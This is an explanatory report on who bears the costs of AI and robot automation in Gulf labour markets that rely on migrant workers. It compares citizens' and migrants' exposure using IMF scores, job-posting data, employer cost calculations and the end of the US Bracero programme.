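# Who absorbs automation shocks in economies that depend on migrant labour

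## How labour markets built on migrant work are organised

In the six Gulf states (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates), most workers are migrants whose right to live in the country depends on a temporary permit. Citizens tend to work for the state or in private-sector jobs that the law reserves for them. Singapore and Malaysia have milder versions of this arrangement. When a technology such as AI automates work in these economies, the workers whose tasks it takes over may not be the ones who end up poorer, because citizens and migrants differ in pay, legal rights and what they can ask of the government.

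About 30 million foreign nationals live in the Gulf states, making up more than half of the population, according to Migration Information Source's *As the Gulf Region Seeks a Pivot*. In 2022, their share ranged from 40% of residents in Oman to 88% in Qatar. They make up an even larger share of the workforce. GCC-Stat, the joint statistical office of the six states, counted 37.9 million workers in 2025, according to Akhbar Al-Khaleej's *37.9 مليون عامل في سوق العمل الخليجي بنمو 6.3% خلال 2025* (2026). Citizens made up 21.2% of workers in the five states for which GCC-Stat has a breakdown by nationality (all but the UAE).

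### Two labour markets in one country

In what researchers call a dual labour market, citizens and migrants work in different sectors, at different pay and under different rules. Hertog's *The future of migrant work in the GCC* describes a Gulf version in which migrants from low-wage countries hold most private jobs and citizens work mainly in the public sector. This description is broadly right, but it fits some of the six GCC states much better than others.

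In the table below, the totals and the citizens' shares are GCC-Stat figures for 2025, except Kuwait's, which are Central Statistical Bureau figures for the end of June 2026 that إبراهيم (2026) reported in *3 044 ملايين شخص في سوق العمل الكويتي بنهاية يونيو 2026*. The main source for private jobs is GLMM's *GCC*, a compilation of national statistics by the Gulf Labour Markets, Migration and Population programme, with figures for 2024 (2023 for Bahrain). Kuwait's private-sector share is for June 2026, comes from GPA's consultancy post *Public-private employment divide persists*, and leaves out domestic workers. The last column is rougher because it divides the citizens in private jobs by all citizens at work, and the two numbers often come from different sources or years.

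| State | Workers (millions) | Citizens' share of all workers | Non-citizens' share of private-sector workers | Share of working citizens who have private jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saudi Arabia | 19.0 | 22.1% | 79.7% | about 60% |
| UAE | 10.0 | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Kuwait | 3.0 | 14.2% | 96.4% | about 14% |
| Oman | 2.7 | 32.9% | 78.0% | about 45% |
| Qatar | 2.2 | 5.7% | 99.4% | under 10% |
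| Bahrain | 0.9 | 28.3% | 81.9% | about 40% |

Kuwait and Qatar are the textbook cases of citizens working mainly for the government. About four fifths of working Kuwaitis have government jobs. The civil information authority counted 395,300 in government and 67,200 in private firms at the end of 2025, according to The Times Kuwait. (That authority counts some 60,000 more working citizens than the statistical bureau does, so small differences between Kuwaiti figures mean little.) Saudi Arabia no longer fits the pattern. Jadwa Investment's *Saudi Labor Market Update* (2026) puts the number of Saudis in private jobs at 2.55 million at the end of 2025, well over half of all Saudis at work and up from fewer than 2 million in 2021. An AI system that displaces private office staff can therefore affect many citizens in Riyadh, but would affect few in Kuwait City unless ministries there bought it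 too.

Georgetown University's *AI and Opportunities for Local Talent in the Gulf* estimates that citizens hold about 85% of government jobs and 16% of private ones. Most Gulf governments reserve public posts for citizens where they can, but Qatar and the UAE have too few citizens to do so. Oman Observer's *GCC workforce reaches 31.8 million* gives similar figures but reports them as the share of working citizens employed in each sector, with 83.5% in government and 14.2% in private firms. That can't be right, because GLMM's table has about 2.2 million Saudis in private jobs in 2022, which is nearly two fifths of the 5.6 million working citizens the newspaper gives for the whole region. The newspaper's percentages make sense if they are the citizens' share of the jobs in each sector.

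Reliance on migrant workers has not fallen despite years of policies meant to reduce it. From 2021 to 2025, the migrant workforce grew by 9.1% a year and the citizen workforce by 4.4%, according to GCC-Stat figures reported in Muscat Daily.

Kuwait offers the clearest comparison of citizens' and migrants' pay. In 2024 the average Kuwaiti earned 1,568 dinars a month, while the average migrant earned 762 in government and 320 in a private firm, according to Arab Times' *Salaries on the rise for Kuwaitis and expats*. By June 2026 Kuwaitis in private firms averaged 1,433 dinars, roughly four and a half times what migrants in private firms earned in 2024, based on Arab Times' *Kuwait private-sector salaries for Kuwaiti citizens jump 29.1%* (2026). The gap is narrower in government, where The Times Kuwait gives averages of 1,602 dinars for citizens and about 641 for non-citizens.

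Different jobs explain part of the pay gap between citizens and migrants, since the migrant average includes building labourers as well as accountants. But Saudi men in Saudi Arabia in 2012 earned on average two to seven times as much as foreign men in the same category of occupation, according to Migration Information Source. Not all citizens earn well, however. Median private-sector pay for Bahraini citizens in the third quarter of 2025 ranged from 1,380 Bahraini dinars a month in electricity and gas to 350 in construction, hotels and restaurants, according to The Daily Tribune's *Bahraini private-sector median pay ranges from BD1,380 to BD350 in Q3 2025*.

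### Sponsorship, quotas and levies

Sponsorship, or *kafala*, ties a migrant's legal residence to an employer or other sponsor, who issues the contract and takes legal and financial responsibility for the worker. A migrant who loses the job may therefore lose the right to stay. Stricter versions also require the sponsor's written consent before the worker can change jobs or leave the country. The practice dates from British colonial rule, and after independence the Gulf governments handed the sponsorship of foreigners to citizens and citizen-owned companies. Migration Information Source links its survival to oil. The Gulf states are rentier states, funded mainly by income from resources or assets instead of taxes on their people's work. Their rulers secured citizens' loyalty partly by sharing that income through well-paid government posts, public services and subsidies. Each new citizen would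 have reduced everyone else's share, and sponsorship let the economy take in millions of workers who would never qualify for a share. Since 2009 several states, including Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, have loosened the rules on changing jobs and leaving the country. The core of the system survives in most of the region, and domestic and farm workers have gained least from the changes.

A nationalisation quota requires a firm to fill a minimum share or number of its jobs with citizens. Saudi Arabia's programme, Nitaqat, began in 2011. Its requirements vary with a firm's sector and size, but firms of any size must staff some functions, such as client services and human resources, entirely with Saudis. The phase that began in January 2026 aims to add 340,000 private-sector jobs for Saudis in three years, according to Jadwa Investment. Governments turned to quotas when they could no longer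 afford to hire every young citizen. Large, better-educated cohorts were leaving school while unstable oil prices squeezed public payrolls, and unemployment among citizens rose after the 2008 financial crisis. Private employers had little reason to hire young citizens when migrants cost less. Hertog notes that the heaviest users of such rules have been Bahrain, Oman and Saudi Arabia, the three states with serious unemployment among citizens. The Saudi rate was 6.4% in early 2026, according to Zawya's *Saudi unemployment falls to 6.4% as women's jobless rate drops to 9%*. Quotas are also politically useful because they let people claim private-sector jobs on the basis of citizenship. Governments can also move citizens into private work by making public jobs less attractive, and the IMF (2026) urges Kuwait to do this by shrinking the government pay premium.

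A levy is a fee that employers pay the state for each migrant worker. Like a quota, it encourages firms to hire citizens, but it does so by making migrants relatively more expensive and leaves the choice to the firm. It also raises money, which matters to governments that are reluctant to tax their own citizens. Saudi Arabia quadrupled its fees on foreign nationals and their dependants in 2017, and many families left the country. A flat levy raises the cost of low-paid workers by the largest proportion. A charge of 50 a month adds a fifth to the cost of a worker who earns 250, but only a fortieth to the cost of one who earns 2,000. Hertog expects employers to respond by hiring fewer and more skilled migrants, which spreads the charge over more output and makes a quota easier to meet.

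### Three groups of migrants

"Migrant worker" covers a hotel cleaner and a heart surgeon, and AI threatens them in different ways.

Manual and domestic workers, who build, drive, clean, cook and look after children, are a very large group. Domestic workers alone are about a quarter of employed people in Kuwait. AI software can do little of this work, so the direct threat to their jobs is small for now. But their legal and bargaining position is weak. Their pay is low, sponsorship reforms have mostly not reached them, and foreign workers in the Gulf rarely have unions. AI could still hurt them indirectly. If an office closes, its cleaners lose that work, and a family that loses a salary may let its driver go.

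Clerical and service workers keep accounts, process documents, answer customers and staff shops and hotels. In the Georgetown article, Anil Khurana, who directs a business education centre at the university, expects AI to affect junior and mid-level office jobs most, and judges that migrants hold a large majority of them. Young Saudis and Emiratis are training for the same jobs. Migrant clerical and service workers therefore face pressure both from software that takes over tasks and from quotas that reserve the remaining posts for citizens. Employers can also move some of the work abroad, as Gulf banks had already done with back-office operations when Hertog wrote.

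Professionals, such as engineers, doctors and managers, are a minority. In Saudi Arabia, the highly skilled made up about 16% of foreign private-sector employees in mid-2024. Hertog points out that professionals often cost as much in the Gulf as in a rich Western country, so an employer can save a lot by replacing one. But governments compete for them. The UAE grants some of them residence for five or ten years, and Saudi Arabia sells a permanent permit that needs no sponsor for 800,000 riyals (about $213,000). A professional with such a permit can lose a job and stay to look for another. Quotas have also begun to cover professionals. Recent Saudi rules apply to dentistry, pharmacy and radiology, and several fields of engineering have a 30% requirement.

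### From a shock to a loss

Economists use the word incidence to describe who finally bears a cost after employers, workers and governments have all adjusted. This is often not the party legally required to pay. For example, an employer pays the levy on a migrant, but if the employer then offers migrants lower wages to make up for it, the migrants bear the levy. A loss from automation can shift in the same way, passing through four steps before it reaches whoever finally bears it.

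Exposure is the extent to which AI could perform the tasks in a job, whether or not anyone uses it to do so. Exposure alone does not harm workers. Adoption, the next step, is the employer's decision to use the system, which depends on what the system and the worker each cost. A worker whose labour is cheap enough can therefore keep doing a fully exposed job for years.

An employer that has adopted AI may dismiss workers, pay them less, or keep everyone and stop recruiting. Dismissal can also force migrants to leave the country. Departures and cancelled recruitment are easy to miss because the host country's unemployment rate excludes migrants who have gone home and people who never got a visa.

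The last step is compensation. A government may pay a benefit to those who lose or find them a public job, which moves part of the loss to the state budget. A government that does this for citizens may not do it for migrants.

Exposure and incidence can differ widely, as an invented office of ten people illustrates. Four are citizens, who handle personnel files and customer enquiries for 1,400 dinars a month each. The other six are migrants: three bookkeeping clerks who earn 400 dinars a month each, a driver, a cleaner and an electrician. All four citizens and half of the migrants are exposed, because AI could do most of the citizens' and clerks' work. It could do almost none of the work of the driver, the cleaner or the electrician.

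The firm buys a system that does the work of three of its seven desk staff, and any four of the seven could do the remaining work. If wages were the only consideration, the firm would dismiss three citizens and save 4,200 dinars a month. But a quota requires it to employ at least four citizens, so it dismisses the three migrant clerks and saves 1,200. The citizens were the more exposed group but lose nothing, while half of the migrants lose their jobs and may have to leave the country. Protecting the citizens also costs the owner 3,000 dinars a month in forgone savings.

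A different rule would shift the loss without changing anyone's exposure to automation. Without the quota, three citizens would lose their jobs, and if a ministry then hired them at their old salaries, the state would bear the loss. With the quota in place, the clerks might keep their jobs by accepting a pay cut large enough to make the system not worth buying, in which case they would bear the loss through lower wages. Or the firm might let the clerks' contracts run out and not replace them. If the clerks had planned to go home then anyway, the loss would fall on three people in Kerala or Manila whom the firm would otherwise have hired.

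## Which jobs AI can do and who holds them

Citizens of the Gulf states are more likely than migrants to hold a job that AI could take over, because a larger share of them work at desks. In Qatar, about a third of working citizens have such a job, compared with fewer than a tenth of migrants. But migrants outnumber citizens so heavily there that they hold roughly three quarters of the jobs at risk.

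These figures use scores that economists built from descriptions of US occupations before AI systems could carry out long tasks on their own. The scores also leave out robots. Accounting for either these newer AI abilities or robots would add far more migrants than citizens to the total.

### How economists score a job

The IMF's method comes from *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023), which builds on an exposure score that Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021. The score links ten applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition, to 52 human abilities, using crowd-sourced ratings of how closely each application relates to each ability. Oral comprehension, for example, is rated 0.89 for translation and 0.37 for image recognition. An ability's exposure is the sum of its ten ratings. An occupation's exposure is the average over all 52 abilities,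 weighted by how common and how important each one is in the job. The weights come from O\*NET, a US government database that describes nearly 1,000 occupations.

A high score means that AI can do things the job requires. The worker might gain from that or be replaced, so Pizzinelli and colleagues added a complementarity score. It is the plain average of six components:

- face-to-face communication and public speaking
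- responsibility for outcomes and for other people's health
- work outdoors or physically close to others
- the seriousness of errors, and how freely and often the worker makes decisions
- how unstructured the work is, and how little of it machines already do
- the education and training the job requires

The idea behind complementarity is that people will not let AI diagnose diseases unsupervised, even if it is good at it, and that workers with long training can learn to use AI as a tool. On a scale from 0 to 1, complementarity is lowest for hand cutters and trimmers (0.31) and highest for oral surgeons (0.78), with a median of 0.58.

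The two scores combine in a simple formula:

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (complementarity − 0.31))

The adjustment leaves a hand cutter's exposure score unchanged but reduces an oral surgeon's to 53% of the original. Pizzinelli and colleagues also sort occupations into four groups by splitting the exposure and complementarity scores at their medians. Lawyers and telemarketers have similar exposure, but lawyers have high complementarity and telemarketers have low complementarity. Studies of the Gulf mostly use these groups and treat a job as at risk of replacement if it has high exposure and low complementarity.

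Because the cut-offs are medians, "exposed" means more exposed than the typical occupation. If 37% of a country's workers have exposed jobs, that does not mean AI can do 37% of the country's work. Pizzinelli and colleagues warn that the exposure score is unsuitable for a headline count of exposed workers, but IMF staff have published such counts for individual countries. These counts are more useful for comparing citizens with migrants than for forecasting how many people will lose their jobs.

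### Rates and headcounts in Qatar

The IMF staff paper *Artificial Intelligence in Qatar* (Yuan 2025) applied this method to Qatar's workforce as of 2023. About 93% of working Qataris had exposed jobs, compared with 33% of non-Qataris. Of the exposed jobs that Qataris held, 65% had high complementarity. The other 35% were mostly clerical, and most of the clerks worked for the state. About 33% of all working Qataris therefore held at-risk jobs (0.93 × 0.35).

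The rate for the whole workforce is much lower. According to Yuan, 37% of all workers are in exposed jobs, and more than 75% of those jobs have high complementarity. At most a quarter of the exposed jobs are therefore at risk, or about 9% of the workforce (0.37 × 0.25).

Yuan does not give a matching figure for migrants, but one can be calculated from the other numbers. If *c* is the citizens' share of the workforce, then 0.93*c* + 0.33(1 − *c*) must equal 0.37, which makes *c* about 6.7%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 workers, with percentages calculated from the unrounded figures.

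| Of every 1,000 workers in Qatar | Citizens | Migrants | Citizens' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All workers | 67 | 933 | 7% |
| In exposed jobs | 62 | 308 | 17% |
| In exposed jobs with low complementarity | 22 | 71 | 23% |

About 8% of migrants hold at-risk jobs, and working citizens are roughly four times as likely to hold one. But migrants in at-risk jobs still outnumber citizens in them by about three to one. A Qatari minister worried about voters' children would care more about the higher risk to citizens, while a recruitment agency in Manila would care more about the number of migrants at risk.

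Rounding makes the citizens' share of at-risk jobs uncertain. The calculation of *c* depends on the gap between 37% and 33%, and because both figures are rounded, the true gap could be anywhere from three to five points. That alone means citizens could be between 5.0% and 8.3% of the workforce and hold between 18% and 29% of the at-risk jobs. Using GCC-Stat's figure of 5.7% for citizens' share of workers in 2025, they would hold 20% of those jobs. "Roughly a quarter" is as precise as the IMF data allow, but no rounding of these figures would give citizens a majority of the at-risk jobs.

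An older estimate gives citizens a much smaller share, 7%. The Qatar Center for Artificial Intelligence's 2020 paper *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Qatarʼs Labor Market* estimated that AI could save migrants' work equivalent to 670,064 full-time jobs and Qataris' work equivalent to 49,764. The centre, part of the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), compared the text of three million US patents with descriptions of about 20,000 work tasks and gave high scores to tasks whose descriptions resembled AI patents. On this basis, it concluded that AI could automate 46.5% of the tasks in Qatar's jobs.

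The 7% and the quarter differ mainly because QCRI's researchers averaged their scores by industry. A Qatari personnel officer and a Nepali scaffolder who both work in construction get the same score, although AI can do much of the officer's work and almost none of the scaffolder's. With this method, citizens can appear more affected than migrants only if they work in more affected industries. QCRI assumed citizens were 5% of the workforce, so their 7% share of the affected work was only slightly higher than their share of workers. The IMF scores each occupation separately, which makes its scores a better guide to who could lose a job.

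The two studies also measure different things. QCRI's researchers measured time saved, so two workers who each save half their hours count as one full-time job, even if both stay employed. They did not account for complementarity and stated that their totals did not represent jobs that would disappear. Albous, Stephens and Al-Jayyousi (2025) still quoted the 46.5% in *Artificial intelligence and the Gulf Cooperation Council workforce*, but a score built on patents filed before 2020 is weak evidence about current AI.

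### Saudi citizens in private firms

Saudi Arabia has many more citizens in private office jobs than Qatar. Mulligan, an economist at the Saudi research centre KAPSARC, applied the IMF method to Saudi workers and found women and young people particularly vulnerable to replacement. *GenAI heightens job risks in KSA as green roles expand resilience*, Khattak's trade-press account of the study, reports that between 75% and 80% of Saudis in private firms had highly exposed jobs from 2018 to 2022, and nearly half had jobs with both high exposure and low complementarity.

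Khattak writes that women accounted for 55% of these at-risk jobs and men for 39%, which can't be right because the two add up to only 94%. The numbers make sense if 55% of Saudi women and 39% of Saudi men in private firms had at-risk jobs. More than half of Saudis under 25 in these firms had such jobs, compared with 35% of those aged 45 to 49. In construction, manufacturing and retail, Saudis often do the paperwork while non-Saudis do the manual work, so even a Saudi employed by a building company may be easy to replace with software.

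KAPSARC's figures leave out migrants, so any comparison with citizens is rough. Nearly half of the 2.55 million Saudis in private jobs at the end of 2025, or about 1.2 million people, would be in at-risk jobs. Citizens fill about a fifth of private jobs, which implies that around 10 million migrants fill the rest. About 12% of those migrants would have to be in at-risk jobs to match the number of Saudis, and the implied rate for Qatar's migrants was 8%. Saudis therefore quite possibly hold at least as many of the at-risk jobs in private firms as migrants do. This comparison mixes years and countries, and the true rate among migrants in Saudi firms is probably above 8%, because the Qatari average includes domestic workers. Even so, the Qatari result of three migrants at risk for every citizen may not hold in Saudi Arabia.

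High complementarity may not protect a citizen's pay either. Karanfil and Mulligan used administrative records to study Saudis in jobs with high exposure and high complementarity. Populer's *Harnessing AI for a Diversified Knowledge Economy in Saudi Arabia* summarizes their paper as finding that these jobs tend to pay more, but that an influx of workers with similar skills can reduce that premium. A government that steers many young citizens into the same seemingly safe occupations could therefore lower pay in those occupations.

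### Job postings in the UAE

The UAE has no breakdown by citizenship, but it does have a newer score built from local jobs. Dawoud and Habashy (2026) collected 23,739 online job postings from June and July 2025 for *The Emerging 'Hybrid Professional'*, published by the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank. They used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to list up to 15 tasks in each posting, classify each task as primary, secondary or ancillary, and assess whether AI could automate it. Primary tasks count for 60% of a job's score, secondary tasks 30% and ancillary tasks 10%. Three labour-market experts checked a sample and agreed with the model's output more than 90% of the time.

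The average posting scored 28.5 out of 100. Clerical support workers scored 53.8, and the general and keyboard clerks among them scored 73.0. Professionals averaged 29.3 and managers 22.8, while manual labourers, cleaners and drivers all scored below 10.

Dawoud and Habashy argue that migrants hold most of the automatable jobs, so automation could reduce the UAE's reliance on foreign workers without much disruption for citizens. Their data can't confirm this because job postings don't record who was hired. They also warn that the government is guiding citizens into the administrative work that AI can do most easily, which is in tension with their claim that citizens would face little disruption. The sample includes few of the jobs where migrants are most numerous. Agencies recruit many low-skilled workers without posting the jobs online, and elementary occupations such as cleaning and labouring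 made up only 1.4% of the postings.

The IMF's count for Qatar may be too low. Yuan places technicians and associate professionals, as a group, among those whom AI would help. But in the UAE postings, associate professionals in business and administration, such as bookkeepers and office supervisors, scored 48.0, close to the clerks' score. They have more training than clerks but do much of the same kind of work. If AI replaces some of them too, more than 93 in 1,000 jobs in Qatar are at risk.

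### Why older studies put migrants at greater risk

Estimates from before the current wave of AI tended instead to put migrants at greater risk than citizens. McKinsey's 2018 report *Are Middle East workers ready for the impact of automation?* covered Egypt and five Gulf states (all but Qatar) and estimated that machines could automate 45% of existing work. McKinsey considered migrants more likely than citizens to be displaced, and estimated that more than 60% of migrants in industries such as construction, manufacturing and administration could lose their jobs. It considered people with a high-school education or less the most vulnerable.

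Cote's *Adapting to Change* found a similar ranking for Saudi Arabia, using automation probabilities that Frey and Osborne published in 2013. Saudi men were least at risk, and migrant women, most of whom do domestic work, were most at risk. The table shows some of Cote's probabilities beside the scores from the UAE postings. The occupational groups do not match exactly, and the UAE scores are shares of tasks rather than probabilities, so only the order within each column means much.

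| Kind of work | Cote (probability of automation) | Dawoud and Habashy (score out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domestic work and cleaning | 68% | 7.2 |
| Construction trades | 62% | 9.0 |
| Machinery operation and driving | 61% | 9.6 |
| Management | 31% | 22.8 |
| Health care | 25% | 11.7 |
| Teaching | 20% | 10.9 |

Manual jobs are at the top of one column and the bottom of the other. Frey and Osborne estimated what computers and robots together might eventually do. Dawoud and Habashy asked what generative AI can do, and they instructed the model to treat tasks that need physical capabilities as not automatable. A cleaner's low score mostly results from that instruction. The instruction is reasonable for a study of office software, but the score doesn't show that cleaners are safe from machines in general. Felten and his co-authors also left robots out of their exposure score, so the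 same caution applies to the IMF figures.

Different ways of measuring exposure often lead to contradictory conclusions, according to a systematic review cited in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (November 2026). The paper itself tests how much measured exposure depends on choices such as the weight given to tasks that AI can do only with additional software. In the Gulf, the choice that matters most is whether to count robots, since few citizens do manual work and most migrants do.

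### What AI agents change for office workers

Pizzinelli and colleagues published their scores in 2023, when chatbots mostly answered one request at a time. As of late 2026, AI agents plan and carry out many steps on their own, and in software they often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. This mainly strengthens an already bad forecast for clerks. The effect on professionals is harder to assess, because the IMF method assumes that AI will help most of them.

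Some parts of the complementarity score are more outdated than others. Pizzinelli and colleagues gave higher scores to jobs that need long training because highly trained workers could learn to use AI. That reasoning is weaker if an agent can do the trained work itself. Training is one of six components, so changing its value can move a job into a different group. A hypothetical profession with a complementarity of 0.65 and the highest training level would fall to about 0.52 if its training component were cut from 100 to 20, the value for jobs that need almost no training. That is below the 0.58 cut-off, so the profession would move from "helped" to "at risk".

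The need for human responsibility and the consequences of errors should limit automation for longer, because they depend on law and public trust as well as on what AI can do. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) makes the fullest case for this view. In its model, even the most exposed professions, such as data scientists and editors, are not completely replaced. AI takes over the lower-risk tasks, and people move to checking results and answering for them. But the paper acknowledges that the model's penalty for risk determines the maximum level of substitution. The need for a responsible human also does not protect every job in a profession. A pharmacy may need a licensed pharmacist to approve prescriptions but employ only two pharmacists where it used to need five.

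Pizzinelli and colleagues wrote that complementarity could matter less as AI becomes more precise and more trusted, even in jobs with heavy responsibility.

Some evidence still supports the distinction. The IMF's *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (2026) links the spread of AI skills to lower employment in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity, as the method predicts. Evidence on actual use is harder to interpret. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) examines use of Anthropic's AI models across countries up to February 2026. It finds that a small group of professionals accounted for nearly all the value of that use in developing economies, while the value was spread more widely in high-income countries. Heavy use by professionals is consistent with AI making them more productive, but also with employers soon finding that they need fewer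 of them.

*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) points out that usage data also reflect only one platform's users and can greatly understate what AI could do where organisations are slow to adopt it. Researchers have begun to measure the use of agents separately. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) looks at how people configure agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and compares the work they hand over with three older kinds of exposure score. Its findings apply more to programmers than to other workers, such as accountants in Doha.

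If complementarity stopped protecting anyone, every exposed job in Qatar would be at risk. Of every 1,000 workers, the number of citizens at risk would rise from 22 to 62, and the number of migrants from 71 to 308. The number rises more steeply for migrants because about three quarters of their exposed jobs are in the "helped" group. Many of those jobs are recent. Yuan finds that high-skilled occupations in Qatar grew by 87% on average between 2014 and 2023, while the workforce grew by 30%. Private firms, where almost everyone is a migrant, created most of the new high-skilled jobs. Foreign engineers and analysts in Qatar therefore have the most to lose if the IMF's assumption about professionals is wrong.

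### Robots and driverless vehicles

Most migrants do work that software alone can't do, so their risk from automation depends on how quickly robots and driverless vehicles improve. Dawoud and Habashy expect robotics to take several decades to threaten manual jobs. By late 2026, robots and driverless cars were in use in the Gulf, though on a small scale.

Driverless taxis have gone furthest. Uber and the Chinese company Baidu opened a service in Dubai in August 2026, starting in the districts of Jumeirah and Umm Suqeim (Cabral, 2026, *Uber and Baidu start driverless taxi service in Dubai*). By then, Dubai's robotaxis had covered more than four million kilometres but made only 7,613 passenger trips (Emarat Al Youm, 2026, *مركبات الأجرة ذاتية القيادة «روبوتاكسي» تقطع 4 ملايين كيلومتر*). That is more than 500 kilometres per trip, so nearly all the driving must have been testing or travel without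 passengers. In November, Uber committed $50 million to bring driverless rides to more of the city by 2027 (The National, 2026, *Uber commits $50m to expand autonomous vehicle services across Dubai by 2027*).

This contradicts the reasoning behind drivers' low score. In the UAE postings, the model rated only 3.5% of drivers' primary tasks as automatable, because driving is physical. Primary tasks carry 60% of the weight, so if all of them became automatable, a driver's score would rise from about 10 to more than 60, above the average clerk's. Self-driving taxis in one district do not yet make lorry drivers or family chauffeurs replaceable, and many drivers also load goods or run errands. But driving is the clearest case of a job done largely by migrants that is rated as safe from automation even though machines have started to do it commercially.

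Building work is harder to automate because every site is different and changes daily. The contractor Innovo and the robotics company FieldAI have begun sending general-purpose robots to building sites, starting with a $462 million housing project in Dubai, according to Zawya's *Innovo, FieldAI deploy general-purpose robots at Mideast building sites*. In Saudi Arabia, drones, ground vehicles and industrial robots inspect infrastructure, map terrain, carry materials and patrol sites, usually in fleets that people supervise, according to Arab News' *Saudi robotics enters its deployment era* (2026). These tasks support construction rather than form its core, so guards, surveyors' assistants and people who carry materials would be affected before bricklayers or plasterers.

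Singapore is openly trying harder to replace migrant builders. *Turning to robots amid S’pore’s construction labour crunch* (Ng, 2026) reports that more than 25 types of robot were in use across 60 building projects there by July 2026, including one that installs concrete wall panels. The industry hopes to depend less on foreign workers and to attract more local ones, but high costs and unproven technology have held it back.

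Office AI offers little relief from dangerous work, though governments and firms often present automation in those terms. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, compared AI exposure scores with working conditions in 754 US occupations and found that more exposed jobs tend to be less dull, dirty and dangerous. Much of this is because exposed jobs involve less physical work, pay better and require more education. Robots could take over the dirty and dangerous jobs, but whether that helps migrants depends on what happens to them afterwards. A scaffolder whom a robot replaces is safer but may have to go home.

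Even modest progress in robotics would raise migrants' share of the jobs at risk in Qatar. Of every 1,000 workers, about 625 migrants and only 5 citizens hold jobs with low exposure to AI. If robots put a tenth of those jobs at risk, the number of migrants at risk would rise from 71 to about 134, while the number of citizens at risk would barely change. Citizens' share of at-risk jobs would fall from 23% to 14%.

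Homes may be the last workplaces that robots reach, because each is laid out differently and the work includes caring for children and elderly people. They are also where capable robots would affect the most migrants. Pearson's *Lost in Transition* (2025) quotes official figures showing that 13.6 million non-Saudis were working in Saudi Arabia in early 2025, almost 30% of them in domestic jobs. That is about four million people, roughly the number of Saudis in work.

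## How the price of migrant labour affects the decision to automate

Low pay does much more to deter employers from replacing migrant labourers with robots than from replacing migrant clerks with AI software. A robot can cost as much as many years of a labourer's pay, so an employer who can easily hire another labourer has little reason to buy the robot. AI software can be cheaper per task than even a poorly paid clerk.

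### What the employer compares

An employer saves money by automating when the machine costs less than the workers it replaces. A migrant costs more than the wage, because the employer may also pay for recruitment, housing, a residence permit and a levy. For a machine that replaces *n* workers, automation pays if:

(purchase price ÷ months of use + monthly running cost) ÷ *n* < wage + housing + permit and levy + (recruitment cost ÷ months the worker stays)

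The table applies this rule to three kinds of worker. Amounts are in Kuwaiti dinars a month (a dinar is a little over $3), and the wages and other staff costs are assumptions. For comparison, migrants in Kuwait's private firms earned an average of 320 dinars a month in 2024.

The robot's price is based on Danish data. *Automation and Low-Skill Labor* (Mann and Pozzoli, 2022) puts the average value of robots that firms bought at about 870,000 kroner, or roughly 40,000 dinars. Spread over a working life of 12 years, that is 278 dinars a month. Servicing, power and interest add another 333 dinars a month, assuming they cost 10% of the robot's price each year. The AI service's price of 100 dinars a month is also an assumption.

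| Dinars a month | Labourer | Clerk | Professional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wage | 150 | 400 | 1,500 |
| Recruitment, housing, permit and levy | 50 | 80 | 200 |
| Full cost of the worker | 200 | 480 | 1,700 |
| Cost of the machine | 611 (robot) | 100 (AI service) | 100 (AI service) |
| Work it must replace to break even | 3.1 workers | 21% of one worker | 6% of one worker |

The same robot can be a good purchase in Denmark and a bad one in Kuwait, where migrant labour is cheaper. In Kuwait, it has to replace three labourers to pay for itself. On the same assumptions, it would cost about 13,300 kroner a month in Denmark and would have to do less than half of one worker's job. Non-Western migrants there earned an average of 186 kroner an hour between 1995 and 2019, or nearly 30,000 kroner a month for full-time work.

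The robot's price is a rough estimate, because it averages purchases over 25 years and the customs categories behind it include other machines. Even at half that price, the robot would have to replace one and a half labourers to be worth buying.

Professionals' pay varies too much for one figure to represent it. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes Gulf salaries as tiered by nationality, with Western expatriates at the top, Arab professionals in the middle and Asian workers at the bottom. Two hospitals considering whether to automate the same job could therefore reach different conclusions because their staff have different nationalities.

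Pay can also change quickly. Saudi employers used to offer foreign staff at least 40% more than UAE salaries, but by late 2025 the premium had fallen to between 5% and 8% (Qayum and Maqbool, 2025, *Saudi Arabia cuts premium salaries for foreign workers*). If UAE salaries stayed the same, that is a pay cut of about a quarter. Such a cut would barely affect the case for software, because the AI service would have to take over 8% of the professional's work, instead of 6%, to pay for itself.

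### What happened when US farms lost their migrant workers

The calculation predicts that employers will buy more machines when migrants become scarce. This is hard to test because migrants may move to places where firms already rely on manual work, which would make it look as if their arrival had stopped firms from automating. Economists have therefore looked for cases where the supply of migrants changed for reasons unrelated to what local employers wanted.

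The end of the Bracero programme is the best-known case. From 1942, under agreements with Mexico, US farms hired Mexican workers for a season at a time, and the programme grew to almost half a million workers a year. The US government ended it in December 1964 to raise the pay and employment of American farm workers. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states by how heavily they had relied on braceros, who had made up about a third of seasonal farm labour on average in the six most dependent states, while other states had employed none.

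After 1964, wages rose no faster in the dependent states than elsewhere, and few Americans took the vacant jobs. The economists' model implies that losing a tenth of the workforce would have raised wages by about 4% if farms had kept growing the same crops in the same way. The data rule out an effect that large, as well as the 1% rise that the model predicts if farms could add capital but not change their technology or output.

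How farms responded to losing the braceros depended on whether a suitable machine existed. Tomato harvesters had been available since the late 1950s and roughly doubled the output of each harvest worker, but few growers used them at first. Once the braceros left, use of the harvesters jumped in California but not in Ohio, where farms had hardly used braceros. Growers of asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery and pickling cucumbers had no comparable machine, and their production fell in the affected states.

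Inventors also responded to the end of the bracero programme. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, searched US patents on harvesting and mowing for the names of 16 crops. Before the programme ended, foreign workers' share of seasonal labour ranged from 2% for tobacco to 55% for lettuce. Each additional percentage point was associated with 3.3% more patents for that crop afterwards. The effect peaked within three or four years and lasted at least 15. Landowners still lost out, since farm values fell more in counties that had depended more on braceros.

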